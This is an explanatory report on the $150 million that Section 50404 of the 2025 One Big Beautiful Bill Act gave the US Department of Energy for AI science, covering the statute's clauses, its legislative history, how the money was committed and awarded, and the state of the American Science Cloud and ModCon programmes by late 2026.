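# The $150 million for AI science at the US Department of Energy in the 2025 One Big Beautiful Bill Act

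## What Section 50404 orders the Department of Energy to do

Section 50404 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act gives the US Department of Energy (DOE) $150 million for artificial intelligence in science. President Donald Trump signed the Act, Public Law 119-21, on 4 July 2025. The section is titled "Transformational artificial intelligence models" and has fewer than 300 words. The money pays for preparing the department's scientific data for AI models, starting work on "self-improving" models that draw on the data, and offering those models to researchers through cloud computing. Republicans later renamed the Act the Working Families Tax Cut, the name used in the House Natural Resources Committee's *H.R. 1, the Working Families Tax Cut Natural Resources Related Provisions* (2025) and in many DOE documents.

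DOE owns 17 national laboratories. Its Office of Science funds much of their basic research and runs most of DOE's open supercomputers. The Senate Appropriations Committee calls the office the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, with 22,000 researchers at the laboratories and at more than 300 universities. The committee's spending bill for 2026 gave the office $8.4 billion. The $150 million, which DOE booked to the Office of Science, is a little under 2 percent of that amount.

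### How the money reaches the department

DOE normally gets its money from the Energy and Water Development bill, one of the yearly spending bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2024). Section 50404 instead went through budget reconciliation. In that process, Congress first adopts a budget resolution that directs its committees to write legislation changing the deficit by stated amounts. Under special procedures summarized on LegiList, senators can't filibuster the resulting bill and can offer only limited amendments, so a bare majority can pass it.

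In exchange for that speed, the Byrd rule limits reconciliation bills to budgetary matters. Russell and Prosser (2025) write in *Senate Energy & Natural Resources Committee Reconciliation Update*, a memo for the National Mining Association, that the minority party challenges provisions it thinks break the rule, and the Senate parliamentarian decides which language stays.

The $150 million is a mandatory appropriation, so the department can receive it without a further yearly spending bill. The Congressional Budget Office (2025), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, counts the Act's outlays as direct spending, another term for mandatory spending. Its estimate gives totals only for whole titles of the Act, so it does not list the $150 million separately. Title V, which contains Section 50404, has an estimated net saving of $21.3 billion over ten years. The office also expected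 automatic yearly cuts to reach some of the accounts that the Act affects, but did not name them.

Appropriated money reaches scientists in several steps. The White House budget office first releases it to DOE in stated amounts and for stated purposes, a step called apportionment. DOE can then make an obligation, which is a binding commitment to spend, for example by adding money to a laboratory's contract. DOE pays out the cash later, as the laboratory does the work. The period of availability limits only when DOE can make new obligations, which under Section 50404 was until 30 September 2026, the last day of the federal fiscal year. A laboratory may properly still be spending the money well after that date.

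### The text, clause by clause

The full text is in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404 ("Transformational artificial intelligence models")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The official citation is 139 Stat. 153, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes parts of the US Code. The section has four subsections.

**Subsection (a)** defines two terms. It takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 statute, printed in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. The term means a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. This is broad enough to include both a large language model and a small neural network that predicts the strength of an alloy.

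The other term, "American science cloud", means a system of government, academic and private programmes and infrastructure that uses cloud computing to support research, data sharing and analysis, and that complies with the relevant legal and privacy standards. The term is in lower case and describes a type of system rather than naming a programme. No clause orders DOE to build one. DOE needs one only because it is later required to deliver models through it, and on a literal reading it could have combined existing cloud services. It chose instead to set up a new programme, the American Science Cloud (AmSC).

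**Subsection (b)** uses the word "shall" to give the Secretary of Energy two duties. The first is to "mobilize National Laboratories to partner with industry sectors within the United States" to curate DOE's scientific data, so that it is structured, cleaned and preprocessed for use in AI and machine-learning models. This work can include putting measurements from different instruments into common formats, removing faulty records and attaching descriptions of how each measurement was made.

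It is debatable how much curation the clause requires. The verb "mobilize" suggests a duty of effort, to get the laboratories and companies working on the data. But Congress also wrote that they should do so "across the National Laboratory complex" and "so that" the data becomes suitable for AI, which suggests a duty to achieve a result. The first reading fits the grammar better, but the rest of the section still needs some finished data to work, because the models in the next clause must run on it.

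The next clause requires the Secretary to "initiate seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering". The words "initiate" and "seed" mean that DOE must start something small that could grow, but need not finish a model. The only firm condition is that the efforts use the curated data, so a model trained wholly on other data would not count.

**Subsection (c)** covers how the data and models are used. DOE "may", but doesn't have to, use the curated data to develop next-generation microelectronics, meaning chips that use less energy and do more than Moore's law (the long-running trend of fitting ever more transistors on a chip) would allow. The models "shall be provided to the scientific community through the American science cloud", to speed up discovery science and engineering for new energy technologies. This requirement has no deadline, and the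 sentence doesn't specify who must carry it out, though the Secretary is the only plausible candidate.

The statute links the energy purpose to the AI models and the requirement to share them. News accounts blurred this. For example, Zhang (2025), in *Tax and Spending Megabill Boosts Private R&D, Defense, NASA*, a report for the American Institute of Physics, presented microelectronics and energy as two possible uses of the data.

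Subsection (d) appropriates the $150 million "to carry out this section" and sets the date the funding expires. DOE had just under fifteen months from the Act's signing to commit the money.

### What Congress left unsaid

The largest gap in Section 50404 is that it never defines "self-improving". The term could mean a model that engineers retrain whenever a laboratory produces new measurements, a system that repeatedly chooses its own next experiment and learns from the result, or, at the extreme, an AI system that rewrites its own code or training procedure. These differ greatly in difficulty and risk, and DOE could fund any of them under the section's wording.

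The section also sets no performance target, so even a poor model satisfies the delivery clause. It does not divide the $150 million between data, models and cloud, define "the scientific community", or specify who owns what a company and a laboratory make together.

DOE does not have to report to Congress on any of this. Section 40003 of the Act, which funds air traffic control, requires the Federal Aviation Administration to report to Congress on its spending every 90 days, according to the official bill summary on GovInfo. The Byrd rule, which restricts provisions that have little to do with the budget, therefore seems unlikely to explain why Section 50404 has no such requirement, since the one in Section 40003 survived the same process. The reason may simply be the difference in funding, as Section 40003 provides $12.52 billion and Section 50404 provides $150 million. Without required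 reports, anyone checking on Section 50404 has to piece together evidence from budget records and DOE's own announcements.

Section 50404 also does not require a safety test. The US Code prints it as a note to an older statute on DOE's AI research. That statute, in PolicyRisk's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade*, already requires the Secretary to review the department's policies for managing AI risk, but this general duty does not require anyone to test a particular model before release.

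DOE had to fill these gaps itself, and two of its documents show how it read the law. In *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (2025), its call to the laboratories of 22 August 2025, DOE undertook to "develop" self-improving models, where Congress had asked only for seed efforts. It added the task of guiding the generation of new data, and it expected the model-building teams to cover microelectronics as well as energy, although the law made microelectronics optional. These plans go beyond the statute, so falling short of them would not by itself violate the law.

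The other document is the Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025). More than four months after the signing, DOE asked industry and researchers how best to get laboratories and companies to curate data together, which fields of science should come first, how to test whether the models had improved, and what intellectual property terms would suit partners. DOE used the term "self-improving" throughout without defining it. Answers were due by 14 January 2026, eight and a half months before the money expired.

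### From the Senate committee to enactment

The provision originated late, in the Senate. The House had passed its version of the bill in May 2025, and Zhang lists the money for scientific AI models among the final bill's additions. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee released its part of the bill on 11 June (Downs and Picon, 2025, *Committee releases megabill text with land sales*). That text did not include AI, and its energy subtitle covered gas exports, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the cancellation of earlier climate funds and a loan programme (*Energy and Natural Resources Committee Reconciliation Title Section-by-Section Summary*).

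Thirteen days later, the draft included the section. The Senate Legislative Counsel's *Energy and Natural Resources* (2025), a comparison of two drafts dated 24 June, lists both old and new numbers for the sections that the committee carried over. Section 50404 has only a new number, so it was a new addition. Its wording, amount and expiry date match those in the enacted law.

The same draft cut the money for buying oil for the petroleum reserve by $150 million, from $660.5 million to $510.5 million. The cut looks like an offset for the AI money, but it may be a coincidence, since the draft also doubled a water-storage fund to $1 billion and no document ties the AI sum to the oil. Amounts in neighbouring sections kept changing for several more days, but the $150 million did not. The sections on the petroleum reserve and on energy loans both name the recipient and the fiscal year, and they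 give DOE until 2029 and 2028 respectively to commit the funds. Section 50404 names neither and allows the least time of the three.

The record contains little about why Congress wanted this. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee gave the section four sentences in its revised summary of 27 June. They describe a new DOE programme to make existing data "AI-ready" and to start self-improving models that would accelerate innovation in science and energy, but they do not explain why Congress chose $150 million or a fifteen-month window. In the summary, the models go to the "DOE scientific enterprise", a narrower group than the "scientific community" in the statute. The statute's wording governs, so it would be hard to argue that DOE complies if it gives access only to its own laboratories.

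The Senate passed the bill on 1 July, according to *All 69 Anti-Environmental Provisions in the Budget Reconciliation Bill, by Senate Committee* (2025), a list by the environmental advocacy group LCV. Zhang reported that senators voted overwhelmingly that same morning to strike a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, a proposal unrelated to DOE's money. The House accepted the Senate's bill on 3 July by 218 votes to 214.

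### The other AI money in the Act

Readers can easily confuse the $150 million with the $115 million that Section 20008 of the same Act gave to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025) describes the money's purpose in a single line, as "accelerating nuclear national security missions through artificial intelligence". The NNSA has until 30 September 2029 to commit it, three years longer than DOE had under Section 50404. Section 20008 does not require the NNSA to curate data, work with industry or share models. The two sums add up to $265 million for AI at DOE, but none of the NNSA's spending counts towards the duties in Section 50404.

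### A checklist for judging the law carried out

The mandatory clauses and the condition on the money can be reduced to five questions. None of them is about microelectronics, because Congress permitted it but did not require it.

| Clause | Question | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Are laboratories working with US companies on the data? | Agreements that name the companies and give them a part in curation. Selling DOE computing time is not enough. |
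| (b)(1) | Is DOE data now fit for AI? | Datasets from laboratories across the complex, documented well enough for another team to train a model on them. |
| (b)(2) | Have seed efforts for self-improving models begun? | Funded projects with start dates, a stated way in which each model improves, and curated DOE data among the inputs. |
| (c)(2) | Can the scientific community use the models? | Named models that researchers outside DOE can run through a cloud system with government, academic and private parts. |
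| (d) | Did DOE commit the money in time and for this purpose? | Budget records of obligations made by 30 September 2026, traceable to Section 50404. |

DOE could satisfy the question on seed efforts with a signed award and a credible plan, and budget records alone can settle the question on money. The question on data is harder and requires judgement, because the statute doesn't specify how much data is enough. A handful of datasets from two or three laboratories would be weak evidence of work "across the National Laboratory complex".

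Access to the models is the hardest requirement to meet because it depends on all the earlier work. Section 50404 sets a deadline only for the money, not for model access, the data work or the seed efforts. If no outside researcher could use a model on 30 September 2026, DOE could still answer that its duty continued and that laboratories were finishing the work with money already committed. That answer would be fair for a while, provided the money had really been committed and someone was building the models.

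## How the $150 million was released, committed and awarded

DOE committed about $98 million of the $150 million within three months of the Act's signing. It carried the other $52 million or so into fiscal 2026, the last year it could make new commitments. It is much less clear what happened to the rest, because the White House budget office's public releases show what DOE was allowed to commit in 2026, not what it committed.

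| Date | Step | Section 50404 money |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2025 | The President signs the Act | $150,000,000 |
| 22 August 2025 | DOE opens two competitions to its laboratories | $70 million on offer |
| 30 September 2025 | Fiscal 2025 ends | $98.4 million committed |
| 10 December 2025 | DOE announces awards of over $320 million | Share not stated |
| 25 January 2026 | The budget office releases the whole remainder | $51,585,647 |
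| 27 August 2026 | The budget office repeats that figure | $51,585,647 |
| 30 September 2026 | The period of availability ends | Final balance not shown in the releases |

### The calls to the laboratories

Seven weeks after the signing, DOE's Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme, which runs the Office of Science's supercomputers, opened competitions for the cloud and for the model work. Only DOE's national laboratories could apply, and they had 24 days, until 15 September 2025, to write their proposals.

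The Department of Energy's call for proposals, *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)* (2025), offered $40 million and named the Act as the source. Applicants had to plan for that amount but also describe what they could add if DOE found more money, up to $75 million. Only the ten Office of Science laboratories could propose to lead the work, with one proposal each, but the other laboratories could join as partners. The call did not fund the training of AI models.

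In August, the Department of Energy (DOE) offered up to $30 million over two years, in a single award, for the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) to do common groundwork. DOE cited Section 50404 as the purpose of the call but did not specify which appropriation would fund it. Companies could join a laboratory's team, but DOE asked the laboratories to leave out any AI developer whose presence might discourage its competitors from taking part in a later competition for "AI Model Teams". These public-private partnerships would build the self-improving models and give industry its main role. The call gave neither a date nor a budget for that competition.

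A smaller call the same month, the Office of Nuclear Physics' *Invited Applications* (2025), offered about $10 million to laboratories that would make nuclear physics data usable by AI models and supply it to AmSC. Laboratories had seven days to express interest and until 12 September to apply, and Office of Science staff would review the applications and decide in September. The lead laboratory had to include at least one partner, which could be a university or a company, and could keep no more than 51 percent of the budget. The call mentioned "Administration and Congressional priorities" but did not name Section 50404 as the source of the money.

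DOE chose to move this quickly, although the law left it another full year. National laboratories suited a quick start because DOE can add money to its existing contracts with them without negotiating new ones.

### What DOE had committed by the end of fiscal 2025

The Office of Science table in the President's 2027 budget shows $150 million of mandatory money in fiscal 2025 and no reduction, so the automatic cuts that the Congressional Budget Office expected for some accounts do not seem to have applied to this one. The year's obligations include $98 million for "American Science Cloud (PL 119–21)".

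DOE carried $51,585,647 of the $150,000,000 into the next year, which means it had committed $98,414,353, consistent with the rounded $98 million in the budget. It had committed this 65.6 percent of the appropriation within 88 days of the signing and 15 days after its two main calls closed.

The laboratories had probably drawn almost none of the cash by 30 September, since the budget table lists no payments from new mandatory money in 2025. Scientists may not have started work by then either, even though money had been obligated.

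Despite its name, the $98 million budget line almost certainly covers everything under Section 50404, not just AmSC. DOE announced only $40 million for AmSC, and the account has no other line for this law. The budget office labels the remainder "American science cloud (OBBB - PL 119-21 Section 50404)", with "cloud" in lower case as in the statute. Someone probably used the section's most distinctive phrase as a short title.

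DOE's documents also give different years for the appropriation. The *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Crosscut*, a summary of AI spending in DOE's 2027 budget request, places it in fiscal 2026. A note in DOE's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* places an "artificial intelligence supplement", apparently the same money, in 2025. The note is right, because the Act became law before fiscal 2025 ended. The same paragraph of the crosscut also misdates the executive order for the Genesis Mission, DOE's wider AI-for-science effort, giving November 2026 instead of November 2025.

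Because of this difference, anyone adding up DOE's AI spending by year could count the $150 million twice or miss it altogether. The sum is large compared with the Office of Science's AI funding for 2025, which the crosscut lists as $274 million. If that figure leaves out the supplement, as the office's enacted total does, Section 50404 increased the office's AI funding by more than half.

### Asking industry after the first commitments

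The Department of Energy (DOE) issued a request for information on 13 November 2025, when about two-thirds of the money was already committed. The request described a public-private consortium that DOE "intends to establish". It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 5 December, with replies due by 14 January 2026. On 10 December, DOE announced the laboratory that would run the consortium.

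The replies could still affect how companies would join, but could not have changed who led ModCon or AmSC or the size of those two awards. DOE wrote in the full request that answers would inform "future funding mechanisms", and many of its questions were about matters the August calls had left open. For example, DOE asked whether companies should fine-tune their general-purpose models on its data, or whether those models would improve enough to make custom versions unnecessary. It asked whether to gather the data in one place or leave it spread across the laboratories. It also asked what outside investors might expect in return for putting money into a consortium.

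The most practical questions were about contracts. DOE can use "other transaction authority" to sign agreements outside the standard rules for grants and contracts, and it asked which of its usual patent and data terms caused problems for companies. Respondents had five pages for their answers but could attach proposed replacement wording of any length. On 31 March 2026 DOE posted a sample agreement of this kind, *Other Transaction Agreement for Advancing the Genesis Mission* (2026). The timing suggests that the replies may have shaped the agreement, but does not prove it. The agreement was written for Genesis, not specifically for Section 50404.

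The order of events is awkward for DOE because the first duty in the law is to get laboratories working with industry. DOE's best defence is that it planned two stages from the start and told the laboratories so in August. Common data standards are useful to have before a dozen companies bring data in different formats. But the defence depends on the second stage being funded. At most $51.6 million of the appropriation was left for it, and DOE had to run a competition and sign the agreements before the money expired.

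### The awards of 10 December 2025

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced over $320 million in awards for the Genesis Mission. The money went to four groups:

- AmSC, which is to host and distribute models and data
- ModCon, which is to build the models
- 14 projects in robotics and laboratory automation
- 37 "foundational AI awards" for curating data and refining models

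DOE credited the awards to the Working Families Tax Cut "and other DOE appropriations". It did not give the amount for each group or from each source, so the split has to come from the separate award lists.

The Department of Energy (DOE) list for AmSC has five entries at four laboratories, totaling $40 million. Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory heads the main project, and the other entries are at Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley and Jefferson Lab. The list includes only lead recipients, so Argonne National Laboratory does not appear on it, although Papka (2025), who leads Argonne's part of the work, put its share at $4 million. DOE's list for ModCon has a single entry, $30 million to Argonne under Rick Stevens. Both totals match the August calls, so DOE had not by then announced any of the extra money it had said might go to AmSC.

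Another Department of Energy list, "HR1 and FY 2025 AI Investments", covers $87 million and is the hardest to interpret. H.R. 1 was the Act's bill number, so the title points to two sources of money, the Act and DOE's ordinary 2025 funds. The list has 31 entries, all at national laboratories, and gives no amount for any of them. Their subjects include defects in microchips, enzyme design, fusion materials and particle collisions. Four entries belong to one project, OPAL, which links automated biology laboratories.

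All three lists carry a warning that selection is not a commitment to provide funding. The Department of Energy's *Topical Funding Opportunity Awards* page describes such lists as recommendations at the time of posting and directs readers to a separate award search for specific amounts. The lists are good evidence of which teams DOE chose, but weaker evidence of how much each received.

### How much of the $320 million came from Section 50404

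AmSC, ModCon and the $87 million list add up to $157 million. The closeness of that total to $150 million is only weak evidence that Section 50404 funded them. Even if all of the section's money went to these awards, at least $7 million came from somewhere else, and the other $163 million or more of the announcement has no visible connection to the law.

Three further Department of Energy lists probably make up most of the difference. One covers "hardware-aware" AI for high energy physics, meaning AI built into detectors and accelerator controls. The number of its funding call, LAB 24-3305, dates the call to 2024, before Section 50404 existed. The other two lists name new institutes and chemistry and materials projects under SciDAC, a department programme that pairs scientists with computing specialists. The SciDAC lists include universities such as Purdue and Johns Hopkins, while the three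 lists closest to the law name only laboratories.

| Award list | Amount | Connection to Section 50404 |
|---|---|---|
| AmSC | $40 million | Direct: the call named the Act as the source |
| ModCon | $30 million | Strong: the call cited the section as its purpose |
| "HR1 and FY 2025 AI Investments" | $87 million | Partial: the title names the Act and another source |
| Hardware-aware AI for high energy physics | $22 million | None visible; the call predates the Act |
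| SciDAC institutes | $78.8 million | None visible |
| SciDAC in chemistry and materials | $47.6 million | None visible |
| Total | $305.4 million | |

The total falls about $15 million short of the announced figure. Berkeley Lab, which sorts its Genesis awards by programme, also lists projects from a separate nuclear physics call on AI, and these may account for some of the difference. DOE has not confirmed that its figure comes from these six lists, so the reconstruction is only a reasonable guess.

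Contemporary reporting broadly supports this. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, found that the announcement seemed to mix new initiatives with programmes already planned, some of which had first opened in 2024. She also reported that Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, credited the Act with funding some of the awards. His limited claim is notable because he had strong political reasons to credit the law with more.

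The obligation figures allow a tighter estimate. By 30 September 2025, DOE had committed $98.4 million under Section 50404. At their announced sizes, AmSC and ModCon account for at most $70 million of that, so at least $28.4 million went elsewhere, most likely to the $87 million list. If Section 50404 also paid for AmSC and ModCon in full, at most $80 million of its $150 million was left for that list. On these assumptions, Section 50404 paid for between $98 million and $150 million of the December awards, or about three-tenths to just under half. At least $170 million came from other appropriations.

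The best candidates in the $87 million list are eight entries linked to AmSC. Seven appear on Berkeley Lab's page under high energy physics, nuclear physics and fusion programmes that carry the AmSC name. The eighth, from Los Alamos, has "American Science Cloud" in its title. Even for these entries, a programme's name does not prove where its money came from.

None of the public documents in these records shows how much of any listed project's funding came from Section 50404. Part of ModCon's $30 million could come from a later spending bill, because its funding call made second-year money depend on progress and future appropriations.

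### The last $51.6 million

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released the remainder in stages. On 30 September 2025 it approved an estimate of $50,942,647. OpenOMB, a site that compares each version of these releases with the previous one, shows that a January 2026 revision replaced the estimate with the actual balance. The balance was $643,000 higher because DOE had committed slightly less than expected by the end of the year.

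In its official January file, OMB (2026) made the whole $51,585,647 available at once, although it released some other money in the same account quarter by quarter. The file's only footnote is about rounding. So OMB was not holding the money back or attaching special conditions to it, and any delay after January was due to DOE or the laboratories.

On 27 August 2026, five weeks before the deadline, OMB (2026) approved another version with the same amount for Section 50404. This amount is the balance on 1 October 2025 and the ceiling on new commitments for the year. It stays the same however much DOE commits, so it does not show whether DOE had committed any of the money in the eleven months since.

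The August file shows that DOE had recovered $17.7 million from previous-year commitments that it later reduced or cancelled, up from $4.1 million in January. That total covers all of the account's two-year money, including funds from the ordinary 2025 spending law. If some of it came from Section 50404 awards, the $98.4 million has since shrunk. The amount released for Section 50404 did not grow, which is mild evidence against that.

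The 2027 budget also doesn't show whether DOE expected to commit more of the money in 2026. Its "American Science Cloud" line is blank for that year, but the 2026 column puts the office's direct obligations at $8.4 billion, exactly the year's new appropriations, so it leaves out all carried-over money. That $8.4 billion includes a different $150 million, which DOE transferred from another account and which is unrelated to Section 50404.

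Since 30 September 2026, DOE has been unable to use any leftover money for a new award, such as a new AI Model Team. Under general federal law, it can keep paying existing commitments, including certain increases in their cost, for five years, which is more than enough time for ModCon's two-year project. The account closes on 30 September 2031, and the Treasury then cancels whatever is left.

Two documents should show what happened to the missing balance. Agencies report the state of each account to the budget office on a form called the SF-133, and the one for September 2026 should show how much of the account's money expired unused. The President's 2028 budget, normally due in early 2027, should give the amount that DOE actually committed in 2026 on the "American Science Cloud" line, which is now blank.

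## What the data, model and cloud programmes do

ModCon prepares scientific data and writes shared software for AI models. AmSC provides the computers and online services to run them. Parts of both were working by late 2026, but only approved research teams could use AmSC. The models DOE listed for its main gateway came from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not from ModCon.

### ModCon's teams

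Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory directs ModCon, and Court Corley of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is his deputy. In slides for a town hall on 3 April 2026, ModCon (2026) set out four core teams.

| Core team | Laboratories of its leaders | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Data Brokers and Standards | Jefferson Lab, Idaho, National Laboratory of the Rockies | Finds datasets, sets standards for describing them and helps laboratories publish them |
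| Baseline AI research (BASE) | Berkeley Lab, Pacific Northwest | Writes shared software, in six groups: data preparation, agents, self-improvement, multimodal models, evaluation, and safety and security |
| Best Practices for Scientific Workflows | Argonne, Oak Ridge | Studies where AI speeds up research and runs a leaderboard |
| Intellectual Property and Partnership Formation | Argonne, SLAC, Idaho | Writes agreements with companies and between laboratories |

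These teams support separate "model teams", each working on one field of science. ModCon's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026) lists 16 early model teams, on subjects including fusion, the power grid, critical minerals and microchips. Small pilot projects also curate data for a single discipline each, according to *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026), a paper by astronomers who hope to use the system.

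The agents group in BASE, under Ian Foster of Argonne, writes software for coordinating thousands of AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model plans steps and calls other software to carry them out. In one run on 2,048 nodes of Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, a Llama model from Meta processed 1.4 billion tokens (word fragments) in 35 minutes, or about 670,000 a second. This is good evidence that the software can keep a very large machine busy, but the token count doesn't measure how much useful science the run produced.

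The partnership team handles the cooperation with industry that the law requires. By April, DOE had approved several standard agreements for working with companies, but the model teams were still writing the statements of work needed before an agreement can be signed.

### How ModCon prepares data

ModCon considers data ready for AI if a researcher can load it straight into a model and has enough accompanying information to understand it. Its data group is building a toolkit in which a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex, runs the preparation steps. The agent can also draft a "data card", a short document that explains a dataset's background, file structure and terms of access. For the most important published datasets, scientists write a longer datasheet that records the data's limitations and the unwritten knowledge of the people who made the measurements.

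In April, users could reach eight data catalogues containing petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data through one central catalogue. The task was to register open data that laboratories had already curated, so this is little evidence of new curation. ModCon treats curating new data as a separate task. It had started a series of workshops for this but did not report how many datasets it had finished.

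ModCon was also comparing tools that grade how ready a dataset is. Anthropic's Sonnet model generated the comparison table from the team's report, and ModCon warned that missing documentation might have introduced errors.

### What "self-improving" means in practice

Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science* says that ModCon will "build and deploy self-improving AI models". The group responsible for this, led by Ana Gainaru of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has written APEIRON, software that updates a scientific model as new data arrives.

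APEIRON monitors a model's predictions as new measurements come in. The model might, for example, predict the intensity of pulses in an experiment. If the instrument or the conditions change, the predictions can become less accurate, which engineers call drift. When APEIRON detects drift, it triggers further training on the new data and continues to monitor the model's performance.

In ModCon's description, people choose the model and its task, and the software decides when the model needs more training. This is the most modest meaning that Section 50404 allows, and it is far from an AI system that redesigns itself.

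Some officials use the term more broadly. Meta (2026) quoted Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, describing an imaging project that would guide experiments in real time and establish "a continuous, self-improving model of science". AI would also influence what data researchers collect next. This is more ambitious than retraining and depends on far more than one piece of software.

DOE has claimed more for ModCon's AI models than the evidence supports. Its *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes ModCon's "state-of-the-art self-improving AI models" as already underpinning the Office of Science's AI work. In April, however, ModCon still listed the deployment of APEIRON at scale as "in progress", and it gave no accuracy figures from before and after retraining.

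### AmSC layer by layer

The American Science Cloud (AmSC) began on 1 October 2025 as a 12-month project, according to its webinar (American Science Cloud, 2025). It connects existing facilities rather than building a new data centre.

The bottom layer, computing and storage, consists of DOE's supercomputers, the laboratories' data stores, the network between them and commercial clouds. In March 2026 DOE listed 17 initial "infrastructure partners", all at national laboratories except General Atomics, the company that runs the DIII-D fusion facility. By May, researchers could send jobs to the supercomputer centres at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley through a common interface (Childers 2026, *Intro to AmSC for HEP*).

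**Data services.** A catalogue records which datasets exist and where they are. A "lakehouse" stores cleaned data in tables that people and programs can query, and transfer tools move files to the computer where they will be used.

**Model services.** A registry stores each version of a trained model so a supercomputer elsewhere can download the right one. Inference services keep a model running and handle requests to it. The Model Access Gateway lets users reach many language models through one address with one set of credentials. In July, the Department of Energy's *OpenCode Setup Reference Card v3* (2026) listed versions of GPT, Claude, Mistral, Nova and Llama on the gateway. These models are useful for writing code and analysing results, but Section 50404 calls for different ones, built on curated DOE data.

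**Agent software.** This layer includes a chat page, a tool for building agents, and servers that connect agents to data and scientific programs.

**Access and security.** A single login is meant to work across laboratories, with separate controls over who can open each dataset or use each machine. Debbie Bard, AmSC's product manager, said in Department of Energy slides from April that many obstacles to a shared login involve policy and governance rather than technology.

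### Who may use it

In May 2026, only people at DOE laboratories could log in to American Science Cloud. By late October, its *Getting Started* limited access to teams that had a Phase I award from the Genesis Mission's 2026 research competition and DOE's approval to use the gateway.

The leader of an approved team applies for an account and then asks AmSC to create a project. The other members apply to join, and the leader accepts or rejects them. Computing time and model use belong to the project, so an individual can't get an allocation alone. Members from universities and companies can take part, because AmSC creates accounts for people whose institution is not on its login list. But scientists who were not on an approved team could not get access.

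### One project from scan to result

SYNAPS-I, a model team under Alexander Hexemer of Berkeley Lab, analyses images from X-ray and neutron facilities. Berkeley Lab's *How a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation* (2026) says the team will work with seven of these facilities. The team's main task is segmentation, marking the boundary of every grain, pore or cell in an image. Hexemer said that existing models for everyday photographs segment scientific data poorly.

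In the team's demonstration, researchers at Berkeley's Advanced Light Source took X-ray scans of grapevine stems during a drought, and software combined the scans into a 3D image. The team had already fine-tuned two of Meta's open models, DINOv3 and SAM 3, on images from DOE instruments. DINOv3 identifies structures, and SAM 3 outlines them. Together they picked out the vessels that carry water and showed which had dried up.

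According to Meta, the pipeline ran on 300 graphics processors and returned a labelled 3D image in about 15 minutes. Experts had previously needed a month for each point in time. At the new speed, researchers can change an experiment while the sample is still in the instrument. But Meta supplied the models and wrote the account, in which it doesn't report how often the labels agree with an expert's. The 15 minutes also excludes fine-tuning the models.

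SYNAPS-I also works on ptychography, which reconstructs a sharp image from overlapping X-ray patterns. Lab Manager reported a successful test at Argonne of a billion-parameter model with the physics of imaging built in. *Machine Learning-Augmented Acceleration of Iterative Ptychographic Reconstruction* (2026) acknowledges support from ModCon.

AmSC's part in SYNAPS-I is still small. Lee reported for the Advanced Light Source that the team has started using AmSC to transfer files and launch the jobs that reconstruct images. The team was still waiting for the inference service, which would keep its models loaded instead of reloading them for every new dataset. In July the product page, American Science Cloud's *AmSC Inference Engine*, contained the word "Placeholder" and listed the status as "TBD".

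So visiting researchers could benefit from SYNAPS-I at the instrument but still lacked the last step, a model they could call through AmSC from a university office.

### A measured test on plants

*Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller test of AmSC. OPAL is the automated biology project in DOE's award lists. Over 40 days, cameras at Oak Ridge photographed 360 pennycress plants growing with different amounts of nickel. Every hour, software sent the new images to the Frontier supercomputer, where a vision model from AmSC's registry outlined each plant and other programs measured its traits. The results went into the lakehouse. Biologists then asked an agent questions in ordinary English, and the agent used the gateway's language models to write the analysis code.

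Answering questions about data already in the lakehouse took 3 to 10 seconds. If Frontier first had to process images of eight more plants, the answer took about five minutes, or 30 minutes to two hours when other users' jobs were waiting. Recording every step added less than 1 percent to the running time.

The old method took a scientist about 12 hours in total and produced results only after the experiment had ended. Rosendo and colleagues calculate a 600-fold reduction in analysis time. Twelve hours divided by 600 is 72 seconds, so they appear to compare the manual work for a whole campaign with one short session, and to leave out the effort of building the system.

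The earlier answers seem more valuable than the ratio. On 3 May, a biologist's query found five plants whose leaf area had dropped by more than 30 percent in a day, and the agent suggested that watering had failed. Technicians watered the plants, and four had recovered by the next morning.

The study measured speed but not accuracy, which also needs testing. In one sample conversation, the agent described a nickel-treated plant with a leaf area of 110.23 square millimetres as "well above" the untreated plants, although two untreated plants in the same table had leaf areas of 108.26 and 107.22, less than 3 percent smaller. Rosendo and colleagues partly address this kind of error by having the agent return its code with each answer and letting scientists ask it to check a report against the record of what the software did. They concede that a model checking its own output has blind spots and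 that an expert still has to review it.

### What worked by late 2026

| Part | In use | Unfinished | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | General-purpose models and a chat page, for approved teams | Agent workflows, data discovery and model evaluations | American Science Cloud, October |
| Data | Eight existing catalogues; the lakehouse, for OPAL | The lakehouse, for other projects | ModCon, April; Rosendo and colleagues, September |
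| Scientists' own models | Registry of model versions | Inference Engine | Rosendo and colleagues, September; American Science Cloud, July |
| Self-improvement | APEIRON software | Deployment at scale | ModCon, April |
| Evaluation | Development version of a leaderboard | Comparison of models on tasks that DOE teams chose | ModCon, April |

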